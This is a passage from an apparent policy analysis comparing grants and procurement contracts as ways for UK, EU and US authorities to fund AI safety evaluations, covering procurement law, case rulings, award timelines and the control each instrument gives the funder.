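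Capgemini, a large consultancy, supplied services to AISI for payment, which is enough for a public contract. AISI wanted a "Strategic Business Partner" to support it while it hired other firms to help develop evaluations. The Capgemini notice has the most confusing language because it describes AISI as "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (Contracts Finder, 2025), and an American lawyer would associate "stimulate" with assistance. AISI's wish for a bigger market explains why it wanted the services, but doesn't change what Capgemini was selling.

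AISI could have funded researchers directly if it had wanted only to strengthen the market. The UK government's *Guidance for General Grants* suggests a challenge fund for grant schemes that need "significant collaboration or market creation". AISI opened a challenge fund on 5 March 2025, eleven weeks after it signed with Capgemini.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* puts the Challenge Fund's total at £5 million. Contracts Finder (2025) also lists the fund, but gives the procedure as "GRANT". AISI invited experts around the world to address gaps in its priority research areas and welcomed proposals on "other innovative and impactful topics". That freedom is good evidence of a grant, since a buyer rarely lets suppliers propose something it did not ask for. The largest awards, at £200,000, would have been well above the procurement threshold if AISI had been buying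 the research.

AISI's priorities, which included new evaluations, still guided applicants. This alone does not make the awards contracts, because every grant scheme has a purpose. Both this fund and the Smarter Society fund could produce a new test of a dangerous ability, perhaps even from the same team. But the Smarter Society fund existed to add tests to AISI's own suite, while this one supported projects that researchers had designed to make AI safer.

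The Alignment Project is a larger grant scheme for alignment research, which aims to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend. Its funders include AISI, its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. A grant suits this research well because AISI does not need a specific test from it by a set date. Another funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has more freedom than AISI because section 2 of the Procurement Act excludes it from the Act.

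The project's example agreement requires monthly reviews by AISI and monthly performance reports from the recipient, and an AISI research lead acts as grant manager. In the United States, such an award could become a cooperative agreement if an official helped to direct the research, but Britain has no separate instrument of that kind. AISI's scientists can work closely with a recipient under a grant, as long as the project remains the recipient's own.

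On the published evidence, AISI has mostly chosen in line with the law, buying what its own staff needed and giving grants for research that others proposed. After awarding a grant, however, AISI could end up using it to buy a service. If an Alignment Project team invented a good test for deception, AISI might well ask the team to run it on a particular model before release and report privately within a fortnight. That would be a new service for AISI's own use, and AISI should buy it under a separate contract, even if the team had grant money left over.

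## Choosing between a grant and a contract in the European Union

Britain took the phrase "pecuniary interest" from EU procurement law, which still uses it to identify a public contract. The EU has two sets of rules, and which one applies depends on who is paying. When a member state's ministry pays an evaluator, it follows national laws based on Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's main directive on public procurement. When the European Commission spends its own budget, it follows the Financial Regulation (2024/2509), which covers both grants and contracts. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its tenders fall under the Financial Regulation, not the directive.

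### When a national authority is buying

Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) defines procurement as acquiring works, supplies or services through a public contract, whether or not they are for a public purpose. A European official therefore has to justify a grant on the grounds that the authority isn't acquiring anything in return for its money, rather than by citing a public purpose as an American official can.

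Article 2 defines a public contract as a written contract for pecuniary interest under which a supplier carries out works, supplies products or provides services. The supplier can be a university or a non-profit as well as a company. Since January 2026, the directive has applied to central government service contracts worth at least €140,000, excluding VAT.

The directive mentions grants in recital 4, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret its rules. In the text published by the Council of the EU, "the mere financing, in particular through grants, of an activity" does not usually count as procurement. Such financing often comes with a duty to repay money that the recipient doesn't use for the agreed purpose. The word "usually" means that a payment called a grant could still count as procurement if it is really a purchase. Under the same recital, an authority can acquire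 a service by obtaining its benefits, even if it never owns the product.

If a ministry pays €500,000 for a confidential test of its email agent, it obtains the benefit of a service, so it has signed a public contract. If it instead gives the same team €500,000 towards a public benchmark that the team proposed, it is probably only financing an activity.

In *IBA Molecular Italy* (case C-606/17, 2018), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on funding that fell between these two. An Italian region had given a hospital money to produce a radioactive tracer for medical scans. The hospital supplied the tracer to public health bodies in the region free of charge, apart from a fee of €180 per delivery. IBA, a company that made the same tracer, objected that nobody had held a competition. The court held that funding earmarked entirely for products to be supplied free to public bodies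 was a contract for pecuniary interest. Although those bodies paid almost nothing, the hospital was supplying them in return for the region's money.

The hospital was private, but Italian law treated it much like a public one because it was part of the national health system. The court held that this could not exempt it from procurement law. Belonging to a national AI safety network is therefore unlikely, by itself, to exempt a university's work from that law.

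An AI ministry could easily copy the region's arrangement by accident. Suppose it gives an evaluator a €500,000 "grant" to test new models and send free reports to the country's police, health service and tax authority. The three bodies pay nothing, but the evaluator has to supply the reports in exchange for the ministry's money, so the ministry should run a procurement. Earmarking alone doesn't turn a grant into a contract, but in the Italian case the money was for goods that the hospital had to deliver to public bodies. The ministry would have a stronger case for a grant if the evaluator published the reports for everyone as part of its own research.

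Paying only the evaluator's costs wouldn't make the arrangement a grant either. In a 2012 case about an Italian health authority and a university (C-159/11), the court held that a contract can be a public contract even if the payment only reimburses the supplier's expenses. The lack of profit is therefore a weaker argument for using a grant in the EU than the British guidance suggests.

In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (C-367/19, 2020), Slovenia's interior ministry wanted access to a legal database and rejected a company's bid of €0. The company argued that the contract would still give it access to a new market and a reference for future bids. The Court of Justice thought these benefits too uncertain to count as payment. A contract that doesn't legally oblige the authority to give anything in return is not for pecuniary interest, and so is not a public contract.

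The ministry still could not reject the bid simply because the price was zero. The court said an authority running a competition should treat such a bid as possibly abnormally low and ask the bidder to explain it.

An evaluator might likewise offer to test the email agent for free so that it can name a government client on its website. On the court's reasoning, accepting that offer does not create a public contract. But payment doesn't have to be in money. If the ministry promised the evaluator €200,000 of computing time in return for the test, that would count as payment.

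### Article 14 and research contracts

Even when a national authority is buying, the directive may not apply if the work is research. Under Article 14, which *legislation.gov.uk* reproduces in *Scope, Definitions and General Principles* (2016), the directive covers a contract for research and development services only if the benefits go exclusively to the authority "for its use in the conduct of its own affairs" and the authority pays for the whole service.

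The services must also fall under certain codes in the Common Procurement Vocabulary, the EU's system for labelling purchases. One of these codes, 73430000-5, is called "Test and evaluation", but it comes under a heading for research on security and defence materials, so it wouldn't suit most tests of a chatbot.

Here is how Article 14 would apply to four contracts, each for work costing €500,000.

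| Work | Who can use the results | Who pays | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, kept secret | Only the ministry | The ministry | Yes |
| The same research, with the papers and code online | Everyone | The ministry | No |
| The same research, kept secret | Only the ministry | The ministry pays €350,000 and the evaluator €150,000 | No |
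| Confidential test of the email agent with known attacks | Only the ministry | The ministry | Yes, because this is not research, so Article 14 has no effect |

Recital 35 of the directive makes the exception harder to abuse. The directive still applies when the evaluator publishes an account of its research, as long as the authority keeps the exclusive right to use the outcome. A ministry that lets the evaluator publish a ten-page summary but keeps the test itself therefore has to follow the directive. A sham arrangement to share the results, or a token contribution from the evaluator, does not exempt a contract under Article 14. If the evaluator in the third contract paid €500 instead of €150,000, the directive would still apply.

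The condition about benefits is close to the American phrase "direct benefit or use", since both concern what the government wants for itself. But the American test determines whether an agency needs a procurement contract, whereas Article 14 determines only whether a research contract has to follow the directive, and a ministry whose contract is exempt still signs an ordinary contract.

"Exclusively" is also a much stricter test than the American "principal purpose". A US agency that ordered a new benchmark mainly for its own testers, but also let universities use it freely, would be making a purchase and would have to follow federal procurement rules. A European ministry that did the same could probably avoid the directive's procedures, provided that the universities really could use the benchmark. American law has no equivalent of the condition about full payment.

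The British research exemption depends instead on an intended benefit to the public. The third contract in the table, under which the ministry keeps everything secret, falls outside the directive only because the evaluator shares the cost. A British department would need a different argument to exempt the same contract.

When the directive doesn't apply, a ministry must still respect the EU treaties' principles of equal treatment and transparency if evaluators in other member states might want the work. It must also avoid giving unlawful state aid, for instance by paying a company well above the market price. These requirements are much looser than the directive's procedures, and member states have applied them differently.

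### What the 2026 reform would change

The European Commission wants to replace Article 14. In September 2026 it proposed two regulations, the Public Procurement Act and the *European Innovation Act* (2026). The Procurement Act would replace Directive 2014/24 and two related directives, and would exclude all research and development procurement. Contracts purely for research would come under the Innovation Act instead, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. A ministry that wanted to buy both the research and the resulting product could use a new innovation procedure under the Procurement Act.

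The reform would make it less important who benefits from an AI evaluation. Today a ministry paying for research on a secret test set follows the directive, while one paying for research on a public benchmark mostly does not. Under the proposals both would follow the Innovation Act, so the ministry with the public benchmark would face more rules than it does now. For example, it would have to evaluate offers within two months and choose on value for money.

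A ministry would also have to favour European evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*, buyers would have to open these contracts to bidders from the EU and from countries whose trade agreements with the EU cover research procurement, which currently include those in the European Economic Area and the Western Balkans. At least half of the research would have to take place in eligible countries. A ministry could admit bidders from other countries that have procurement agreements with the EU if it would otherwise get too few suitable bids or face disproportionate costs. Ministries might often need that exception, because many experienced AI evaluators are American or British.

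The distinction between grants and contracts seems likely to survive, as the Commission announced no change to the treatment of grants in either set of questions and answers. The EU institutions hope to finish negotiating the Procurement Act in the last quarter of 2027, according to ANCE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The Act would then apply only two years after entering into force, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. On that timetable, national authorities will be using Article 14 until at least late 2029.

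### The Commission's own money

The Financial Regulation defines a grant as "a financial contribution by way of donation". The Commission can use one to fund an action that helps achieve an EU policy objective, or the running of a body that supports EU policy. The regulation defines procurement as acquiring works, supplies, services or property through a contract. As in the directive, a public contract is for pecuniary interest, and the supplier provides something in return for a price paid wholly or partly from the EU budget.

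Although an EU grant is described as a "donation", the recipient has to carry out the project it described, report on it and keep records for auditors. It may also have to produce a long list of deliverables. A grant differs from a procurement contract in that the Commission is contributing to the recipient's project rather than buying a service for itself.

The co-financing rule is one of two financial rules that help to keep grants separate from purchases. Under this rule, a grant should normally not cover the whole cost of a project, but the share it can cover depends on the programme. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, can reimburse up to 100% of a research project's eligible costs, while many grants from the Digital Europe Programme, which helps put digital technology into use, cover half.

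The other rule is that a grant should not produce a profit for the recipient, though there are exceptions. Suppose a company's project to develop a test for AI agents has €800,000 of eligible costs, and the Commission pays half. During the project, the company also charges developers €500,000 to use early versions of the test. With the €400,000 grant, it has received €900,000, €100,000 more than its costs. Where the rule applies, the Commission can recover its 50% share of that surplus, or €50,000.

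These rules follow from choosing a grant. The Commission can't turn a purchase into a grant by asking the evaluator to work at cost and contribute some of its own money, because the Commission would still be getting a service in return.

### The AI Office's tender for evaluations

The AI Office chose a procurement contract when it looked for outside help with enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission announced the contract in April 2025 in a notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

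The Commission linked the work to three enforcement powers. Article 89 of the AI Act lets the AI Office monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Article 92 lets it evaluate those models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The Commission wrote that the AI Office was looking for contractors "in order to carry out these enforcement tasks".

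It divided the work into six lots, or separate contracts within the same tender:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control over AI
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, such as disruption to society or to democratic processes
6. software, cloud infrastructure and methods for evaluating AI agents

For the first five lots, contractors were to hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model might cause harm and to set thresholds for each risk. They would then build new evaluation tools "private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework. The AI Office could also order complex evaluations as it needed them, including uplift studies and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Contractors would regularly brief the AI Office on new models and incidents.

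The tender was worth €9,080,000 when the Commission announced it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the contract notice on licitatia.ro, gives a publication date of 10 July 2025, an estimated value of €9.33 million and a date of 25 August for tenders.

On 2 February 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the consortium for lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio, which also sells biological evaluations to CAISI, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work will last three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on lot 4 as a subcontractor. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, the consultancy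 won the work on sociotechnical risks with several collaborators.

SecureBio will supply the Commission with existing evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and build new ones. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the AI Office can compare a model's scores with theirs.

### Why a grant would have been hard to defend

The AI Office's regulatory role is the strongest evidence that an evaluation it pays for is a purchase. Unlike CAISI, the Commission is a regulator, with powers to evaluate models and act on the results. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. These experts supply a service to the Commission, even though the public also benefits if the Commission gets a dangerous model restricted.

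A grant would also have been a poor fit for the private tools. Recipients of EU research grants normally own their results and often have to share them, but the AI Office needs some tests that developers haven't seen. It could have tried to require secrecy and exclusive use in a grant agreement, but an agreement to make secret tools for the funder is hard to describe as a donation.

The co-financing rule could have made matters worse. If the grant paid only part of the cost, the evaluators would have had to find the rest, and AI developers are among the few organisations with the money and an interest in the work. The AI Office might use the tests to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could hardly accept tests that either company had helped to pay for.

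The best argument for a grant is that much of the work resembles research. FAR.AI calls its part "technical safety research", and a model of how AI might help a terrorist could be useful to other governments and to scientists. The Commission could have used a grant to fund research on such models if evaluators had proposed the projects and published the results. But it would still have needed a contract to order a red-teaming exercise whenever a worrying AI model appeared.

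The Digital Europe Programme paid for the tender, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, but the programme also awards many grants, so the source of the money didn't decide the instrument. The procurement code didn't decide it either. The Commission labelled the tender "evaluation consultancy services", a code that is not on Article 14's list, but a national ministry that bought the same private tools and paid for them in full would have had to follow the directive even if the work counted as research.

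### A grant for testing tools

The European Commission has also offered grants for AI testing, though one of its calls somewhat resembled a purchase. The call was for a project to prepare EU testing facilities that would help national authorities check whether AI systems already on the market complied with the AI Act. The Commission planned to accept applications from 29 February to 29 May 2024. The recipients were to produce a tested set of procedures and tools, training material for the authorities, and recommendations for running the facilities in the long term.

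Like the tender, the project was meant to help public bodies enforce the AI Act. But the facilities didn't exist yet, and the recipients had to work out how to set them up and run tests in them. The Commission wasn't asking them to investigate particular products. Such a project fits the Financial Regulation's description of an action that helps achieve an EU policy objective.

*IBA Molecular Italy* shows how someone could challenge such a grant. The Italian hospital used public money to make a product that it supplied free to public bodies, and the recipients here would use public money to make tools and training for public authorities. The case concerned an earlier version of the procurement directive, but the Financial Regulation also defines a public contract by pecuniary interest, so a challenger could fairly rely on the ruling.

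The Commission could best answer that the hospital was delivering a standard product that IBA already sold, whereas the project was meant to develop methods that nobody could yet buy. This answer is stronger if the recipients designed the methods themselves and if universities and companies can also use them. It is weak for the training material, which was intended for market surveillance authorities and which the Commission could have bought through an ordinary contract.

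## Comparing how long each instrument takes

A grant is reliably faster than a contract only when the agency awards it without a competition. Many officials expect grants to be faster in general, and they have some reason to, since grants are exempt from the procurement regulations and losing applicants have fewer ways to delay an award. But governments normally run competitions for grants too, and since August 2025 US agencies have had to submit discretionary grants (those where the agency chooses the recipient) to a political appointee for review.

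### From the decision to the first payment

The table shows the steps for a competed award, with the usual legal minimum where there is one.

| Step | US contract | US grant or cooperative agreement | UK contract | UK grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Describe the work and check the market | Write the funding notice; appointee reviews it | Write the specification and award criteria | Write a business case; get approval above £100,000 |
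| Advertise | 15 days' notice, then 30 days for bids; less for commercial services | 60 days for applications, or 30 if the agency shortens the period | 25 days for electronic tenders | Department sets the deadline |
| Choose | Evaluate bids | Merit review, then appointee review | Score tenders and explain the scores to bidders | Score applications and check the applicants |
| Wait | None, unless a bidder protests | None | Eight working days | None |
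| First payment | Usually after delivery | Often in advance, for costs about to fall due | Usually after delivery | Usually after proof of spending |

The last row matters most to a small evaluator. An American non-profit can often draw grant money before it pays its staff, while a supplier normally has to do the work and send an invoice before it is paid, so a contract that starts two months sooner can still pay later than a grant.

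### Measured times for US contracts

US agencies measure procurement administrative lead time, the time from asking for offers to awarding the contract. In older figures that Paul Murphy gave to Federal News Network, contracts under $1 million took 54 days and those of $100 million or more took 308. The Department of Homeland Security averaged 47 days, while the US Agency for International Development averaged 298.

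A $500,000 evaluation would be at the short end of that range, but the measure leaves out the weeks officials spend writing the specification and getting the money approved. Planning tables that start earlier give longer times. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* counts from the day the contracting office accepts a complete request, and allows 150 days for most services costing up to $7 million. An old Army table, *Procurement Acquisition Lead Time (PALT)*, allows 120 to 360 days for a new award of $500,000 or more. Both are planning allowances for military buyers, so they are only a rough guide for civilian agencies.

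The evidence for NIST is only indirect. In a 2023 request for quotations, NIST told suppliers to hold their prices for 120 days after the deadline, which suggests it wanted to be able to take up to four months to decide. The European AI Office's much larger tender took almost seven months from the publication of the notice to FAR.AI's announcement that it had won one of the lots.

### What a protest adds

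A losing bidder can protest to GAO. If the bidder files in time, the agency normally has to delay the award, or stop work if it has already signed the contract, until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. The agency can override this stay if it has an urgent and compelling need to proceed, and the imminent release of a dangerous model might qualify.

A late protest does not trigger an automatic stay, which would pause work on the contract. GAO (2025) described a case where the Air Force bought satellite terminals that did not meet its own certification rule. The losing bidder, ATP Gov, did not protest within five days of its debriefing (the meeting or letter that explains a loss), so the winner kept working. GAO upheld the protest, but the Air Force refused to reopen the competition, partly because the work had gone so far that changing supplier would be slow and expensive.

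GAO decided every protest in fiscal year 2025 within 100 days. It upheld only 14% of those it decided on the merits, but protesters got some kind of relief in 52% of cases, because agencies often concede before GAO rules. An agency that concedes may have to evaluate the bids again, so the total delay from a protest can be longer than 100 days. It can also be much shorter if GAO dismisses the protest early.

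Protest filings fell by about 32% over ten years, according to GAO's *Bid Protests*. That figure doesn't show what share of awards are protested, so an agency can't use it to estimate the chance of a protest on its own contract.

### US grants and the appointee's review

Under 2 CFR 200.204, part of the government-wide grant rules, an agency should normally leave a competition open for at least 60 days. It can shorten this to 30 days, or to fewer only in urgent circumstances. Experts then assess the applications in a merit review. The National Science Foundation has long aimed to give applicants an answer within about six months. At that pace, a competed grant takes longer than most small contracts.

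Executive Order 14332, the White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, added another step to the grant process in August 2025. Government Executive (2025) reported that each agency must choose a senior political appointee to review grants both when it announces the funding and when it makes the award, and that grant staff were worried about extra bureaucracy. In *Trump Administration Signs Executive Order Governing Federal Grantmaking*, NADO, an association of regional development organisations, also warned of delays.

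How long the reviews take depends on each agency's process, so an official planning a grant should ask how long recent reviews took. The second review is the greater risk to a timetable because it comes after the evaluator has written its application and the experts have ranked it, and an appointee who disagrees with the ranking can make the agency choose again.

On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed adding this review to the grant rules. Appointees would have to use their own judgment and not defer to peer reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). OMB wanted the new rules in place by 1 October, but a funding law that the president signed on 2 September bars it from finalising them, or anything substantially similar, until after 11 December 2026.

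The block applies to the rule but not the executive order, so agencies still have to run the reviews. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the National Science Foundation removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposed rule, while other agencies were still writing parts of it into their own policies. An evaluator applying to two agencies could therefore face quite different processes.

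The same funding law generally stops agencies from starting new programmes before 11 December, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. Choosing a contract is unlikely to avoid this, because the restriction applies to the activity, not the type of award.

### British grants and the contract standstill

A British department that wants to give an evaluator £500,000 must first get several approvals. Departments need an approval process for grant spending above £100,000, and every grant needs a business case, which officials scrutinise in stages. The UK government also tells departments to consider asking a panel of experts for advice on grants that are novel or contentious. A grant for testing whether AI models can help make weapons could easily count as both.

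Competition is then the default. Under the UK government's *Competition for Funding*, the department has to advertise a competed grant on the Find a Grant website, unless the scheme is too sensitive to publish. The guidance recommends at least two assessors, who record reasons for their scores and meet to agree on them. The same default applies when an evaluator sends in an unsolicited proposal. The department may give a grant without competition only by exception, with a strong justification in the business case.

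A public contract needs a tender period and a similar round of scoring. The department then publishes a notice naming the winner and must wait eight working days before it signs. If a losing bidder starts a court claim during this standstill and notifies the department, the law automatically suspends the award until the claim ends or a judge lifts the suspension.

The research exemption could make a contract faster than either of these routes, because neither the tender period nor the standstill applies. A department that needs to fund a new testing method quickly should check whether the exemption applies before assuming that a grant is faster.

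### The car parks case

Until recently, a British department could expect a judge to lift the suspension in most cases. The government believed that authorities had won about two thirds of such hearings in 2017. Under the old test, the judge considered early on whether money would adequately compensate the losing bidder. If it would, as was often true of a commercial supplier, the judge lifted the suspension and the authority signed its contract.

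The first High Court ruling on the new test, in May 2026, had the opposite outcome. Cardiff and Vale University Health Board wanted a new company to manage its hospital car parks. Parkingeye, which already ran them, lost the competition and sued during the standstill, which the parties had agreed to extend. The health board and Velindre University NHS Trust, which had run the competition, asked the court to let them sign the contract anyway.

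In *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust & Anor*, Judge Keyser (2026) refused to lift the suspension. He thought money would be an adequate remedy for Parkingeye, which would have been enough to lift the suspension under the old test, but he held that under the Procurement Act this is only one consideration. He also recognised a public interest in settling disputes over an award's lawfulness before the authority makes the award, and said that the public interest will generally favour keeping the suspension.

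An authority can still win, but it will usually need a "very persuasive countervailing public interest" or an overriding private interest. The judge had in mind matters such as defence, security or a break in public services. A preference for the new supplier carries much less weight. In this case, Parkingeye would keep managing the car parks, and the new contract offered only modest improvements. The old contract already required one of them, a staffed helpdesk, but the health board had never enforced that requirement.

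AISI would have a better argument than the health board if the contract was for testing a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks and nobody else could do the work in time. It could cite security and point out that a delay would mean no test at all. The argument would be weaker if AISI was only replacing one evaluator with another, because the first could keep testing during the delay, as Parkingeye kept running the car parks.

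The case also shows how long a procurement can take. The authorities advertised the contract on 4 July 2025 and hoped to start it on 6 October, but did not publish the award notice until 24 December, nearly six months after advertising. Parkingeye sued on 19 January 2026, and the judge thought a decision after trial was achievable by the end of the year. If the decision comes at the end of the year, the claim will have held up the contract for over eleven months.

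Other High Court judges don't have to follow the ruling, though a procurement lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought it would be unusual for one to depart from it. The authorities have asked for permission to appeal.

### When a contract beats a grant

An agency can compare the instruments with a simple sum:

expected time = base time + (chance of a challenge × delay if one happens)

A competed contract for the $800,000 uplift study, which NIST could arguably either buy or support, might take 120 days: 30 to prepare, 45 for notice and bids, and 45 to evaluate the bids and make the award. With a 5% chance of a protest that adds 100 days, the expected time is 120 + (0.05 × 100) = 125 days. These numbers are all illustrative.

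Suppose a competed grant takes 180 days: 30 for the funding notice and the first appointee review, 60 for applications, 60 for merit review, and 30 for the second appointee review and the award. With a 1% chance of a challenge that adds 200 days, the expected time is 182 days. The contract's expected time is 57 days shorter, and it would stay shorter unless the chance of a protest rose above 62%.

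The result doesn't depend much on how long a protest lasts. If the agency had to spend another 60 days re-evaluating bids after half of all protests, the average delay would be 130 days instead of 100, but the expected time for the contract would rise by only a day and a half.

The grant is faster if NIST can lawfully skip the competition. Without the application period and merit review, it would take 60 days, or 62 with the same small allowance for a challenge, about half as long as the competitive contract. A contract without competition could be just as quick, but the law allows one only on limited grounds. This difference probably explains much of the belief that grants are faster.

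If the work is really a purchase, though, a challenge to the grant is more likely and could last much longer. HUD's dispute took two years from the competition to the appeal court's ruling. If a challenge delayed the 60-day grant by two years, a 9% chance of one would make the grant as slow, on average, as the 125-day contract.

In Britain, *Parkingeye* has increased the delay from a challenge. Suppose again that 5% of awards attract a claim, that a judge takes about 100 days to decide whether to lift the suspension, and that a full trial takes about 346 days, the time from Parkingeye's claim to the end of 2026. When authorities won two thirds of these hearings, the average delay was about 180 days per claim, which added nine days to the expected time for each contract. If authorities now almost always lose, the average delay is about 346 days per claim, which adds 17 days to the expected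 time for each contract.

An average delay of eight days is small, but the average is a poor guide when the agency has a fixed deadline. One contract in twenty would be delayed by most of a year, by which time the model might be obsolete, and the rest would not be delayed at all. If a US agency needed the uplift study to start within 130 days, the contract in the example would meet the deadline 95% of the time, while the competed grant would always miss it, even without a challenge.

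### Ordering another test

AI developers release new models often, so an agency that tests one will probably want to test the next. How quickly the agency can order more work under the first award then matters more than how long that award took.

Contracts have a clear advantage when the agency can place an order under an existing one. The old Army table allows 5 to 45 days for such an order, against at least 120 for a new award of $500,000 or more. Under instructions from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2021), if the contract already fixes the prices and leaves nothing to negotiate, the order counts as solicited on the day the agency awards it. The official lead time is then zero, which leaves out the time spent writing the order.

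NIST's agreements for chemical and biological tests are a less extreme case. SecureBio's first order took effect 64 days after NIST chose its five suppliers, though some of that time may have passed before NIST needed a test. These are basic ordering agreements, which are not contracts, so an order can involve more steps than one under a contract with fixed prices. Orders can also lead to protests. Of the 1,737 cases that GAO closed in fiscal year 2025, 359 came under its jurisdiction over task-order disputes.

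An arrangement for repeat orders takes longer to set up than a single contract, so it is worthwhile only if the agency expects to need enough tests. Suppose the arrangement takes 200 days to set up and each order then takes 30, while a separate contract for each test takes 90. Three tests would take 290 days of contracting with the arrangement and 270 with separate contracts. Four tests would take 320 days with the arrangement and 360 with separate contracts, so the arrangement saves time from the fourth test on.

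The agency may want this instrument even for two tests, because the agency can do the slow part before it knows which model it will be worried about. When that model appears, the evaluator can start in 30 days instead of 90.

A grant offers nothing similar. A multiyear grant can keep a research team going without a new application, and OMB's proposed rules would encourage such awards, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026). But an agency that wants the team to test a particular model for the agency's own use still needs a contract. If none is in place, the agency has to start the procurement from the beginning while the model's release date approaches.

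## Comparing how much control each instrument gives

An agency that pays for an evaluation may want the power to choose the model, reject a poor report, keep the findings secret or stop paying. A procurement contract can give it all of these powers. A grant gives it fewer, and adding the missing ones may turn the grant into a purchase.

### Nine powers compared

The table covers US law. The contract column cites the FAR's standard clauses, which the FAR Council is still rewriting, so officials should check the current wording. The other columns cite Part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR), the government-wide rules for assistance.

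| Power | Contract | Cooperative agreement | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model and deadline | Yes, in the specification | Jointly with the evaluator, in the project plan | The evaluator proposes them and the agency approves the plan |
| Change the task midway | Yes, within the contract's general scope and with a price adjustment (52.243-1); commercial terms need the supplier's agreement (52.212-4) | By agreement, with officials helping to steer | The evaluator asks and the agency approves (200.308) |
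| Reject poor work | Yes; the supplier redoes it or takes a lower price (52.246-4) | No, but officials can hold back approval for the next stage | No, unless the evaluator has broken the award's terms (200.339) |
| Keep results secret | Yes, if the contract says so | Only for sensitive records that meet 200.338 | Same |
| Stop publication | Yes, with 52.227-17 or a similar term | Rarely | Rarely |
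| Manage conflicts of interest | Exclude a bidder or require safeguards (FAR subpart 9.5) | Require disclosure and set conditions (200.112, 200.208) | Same |
| Use the data and test code | Usually without limit (52.227-14) | Yes, but not exclusively (200.315) | Same |
| End the award | At any time, with compensation (52.249-2) | If it no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities (200.340) | Same |
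| Recover money | Advances for undelivered work, and sometimes the extra cost of a replacement (52.249-8) | Misspent or unspent money (200.339, 200.346) | Same |

Part 200 applies the same rules to grants and cooperative agreements, so the two differ only in the first three rows, which depend on whether officials take part in the work.

The power to change the task matters more for AI evaluation than for most research, because developers replace their models often. If an agency orders a test of an AI agent and the developer releases a new version two weeks later, the ordinary changes clause lets the contracting officer tell the evaluator to test the new version instead. But NIST described its chemical and biological tests as commercial services, and the standard terms for such services require both sides to agree to a change. Before signing, an agency that buys on commercial terms should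 therefore negotiate an option to substitute models.

Under a grant, by contrast, the agency can refuse a change to the project's scope but can't order one. Section 200.308, "Revision of budget and program plans", in eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements Cost Principles and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2025) requires the evaluator to ask before making such a change.

If a supplier's report leaves out half the attacks in the specification, the agency can make it run the missing tests at no extra charge. If the supplier still doesn't deliver, the agency can end the contract for default, owe nothing for the undelivered work and reclaim any advance payments, as Girovasi explains in *Assistance and Acquisition*, a guide for contracting staff. A grant carries no such guarantee, so if models master a grant-funded public benchmark within a month of its release, the agency can't reclaim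 money that the team honestly spent building it.

An agency that funds an evaluation through a grant still gets substantial rights to use the results. Under eCFR's *§ 200.315 Intangible property*, the evaluator owns its test code and can copyright it, but the agency gets a free, irrevocable licence to use the code "for Federal purposes". The agency can also obtain and publish the data. CAISI could therefore use a grant-funded benchmark in its own tests without buying it, but it could not demand exclusive use. The licence also doesn't cover questions that the evaluator wrote earlier with other money.

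Some evaluators also work for developers, which can create conflicts of interest. Suppose a firm earns 40% of its income from one developer and bids to test that developer's new model for CAISI. A contracting officer can exclude the firm or require it to use staff who don't serve that developer. Under a grant, the firm has to disclose the conflict, and what happens next depends largely on the agency's own policy. The UK government's *Grant Agreements* guidance, updated on 15 September 2026, tells departments to make recipients declare that nobody else is funding the same or similar activity, apart from declared match funding. That declaration should reveal whether a developer is already paying for the test.

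### Developers' secrets and dangerous details

A report on a frontier model may contain a developer's secrets, such as how its safeguards work. It may also contain details that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak or a laboratory step that the model got right.

A contract can keep data confidential, but it doesn't do so automatically. The general data clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), 52.227-14, normally lets a supplier publish data that it first produced under the contract. An agency that wants to prevent this has to add a restriction such as 52.227-17, which requires the supplier to get written permission before publishing. Even then, the copy in the agency's files is a government record, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). To withhold it, the agency has to rely on a FOIA exemption, such as those for trade secrets and classified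 information.

Under eCFR's *§ 200.338 Restrictions on public access to records*, an agency may not limit public access to a grant recipient's records about the award, except for personal information and some other sensitive information. To use the exception for other sensitive information, the agency must show that the records will stay confidential and that, if they had been its own, they would have been exempt from disclosure under FOIA or counted as controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that the government still protects). A developer's trade secret would probably qualify. To restrict access to a working jailbreak, the agency would have to find a FOIA exemption or a category of controlled unclassified information that covers it.

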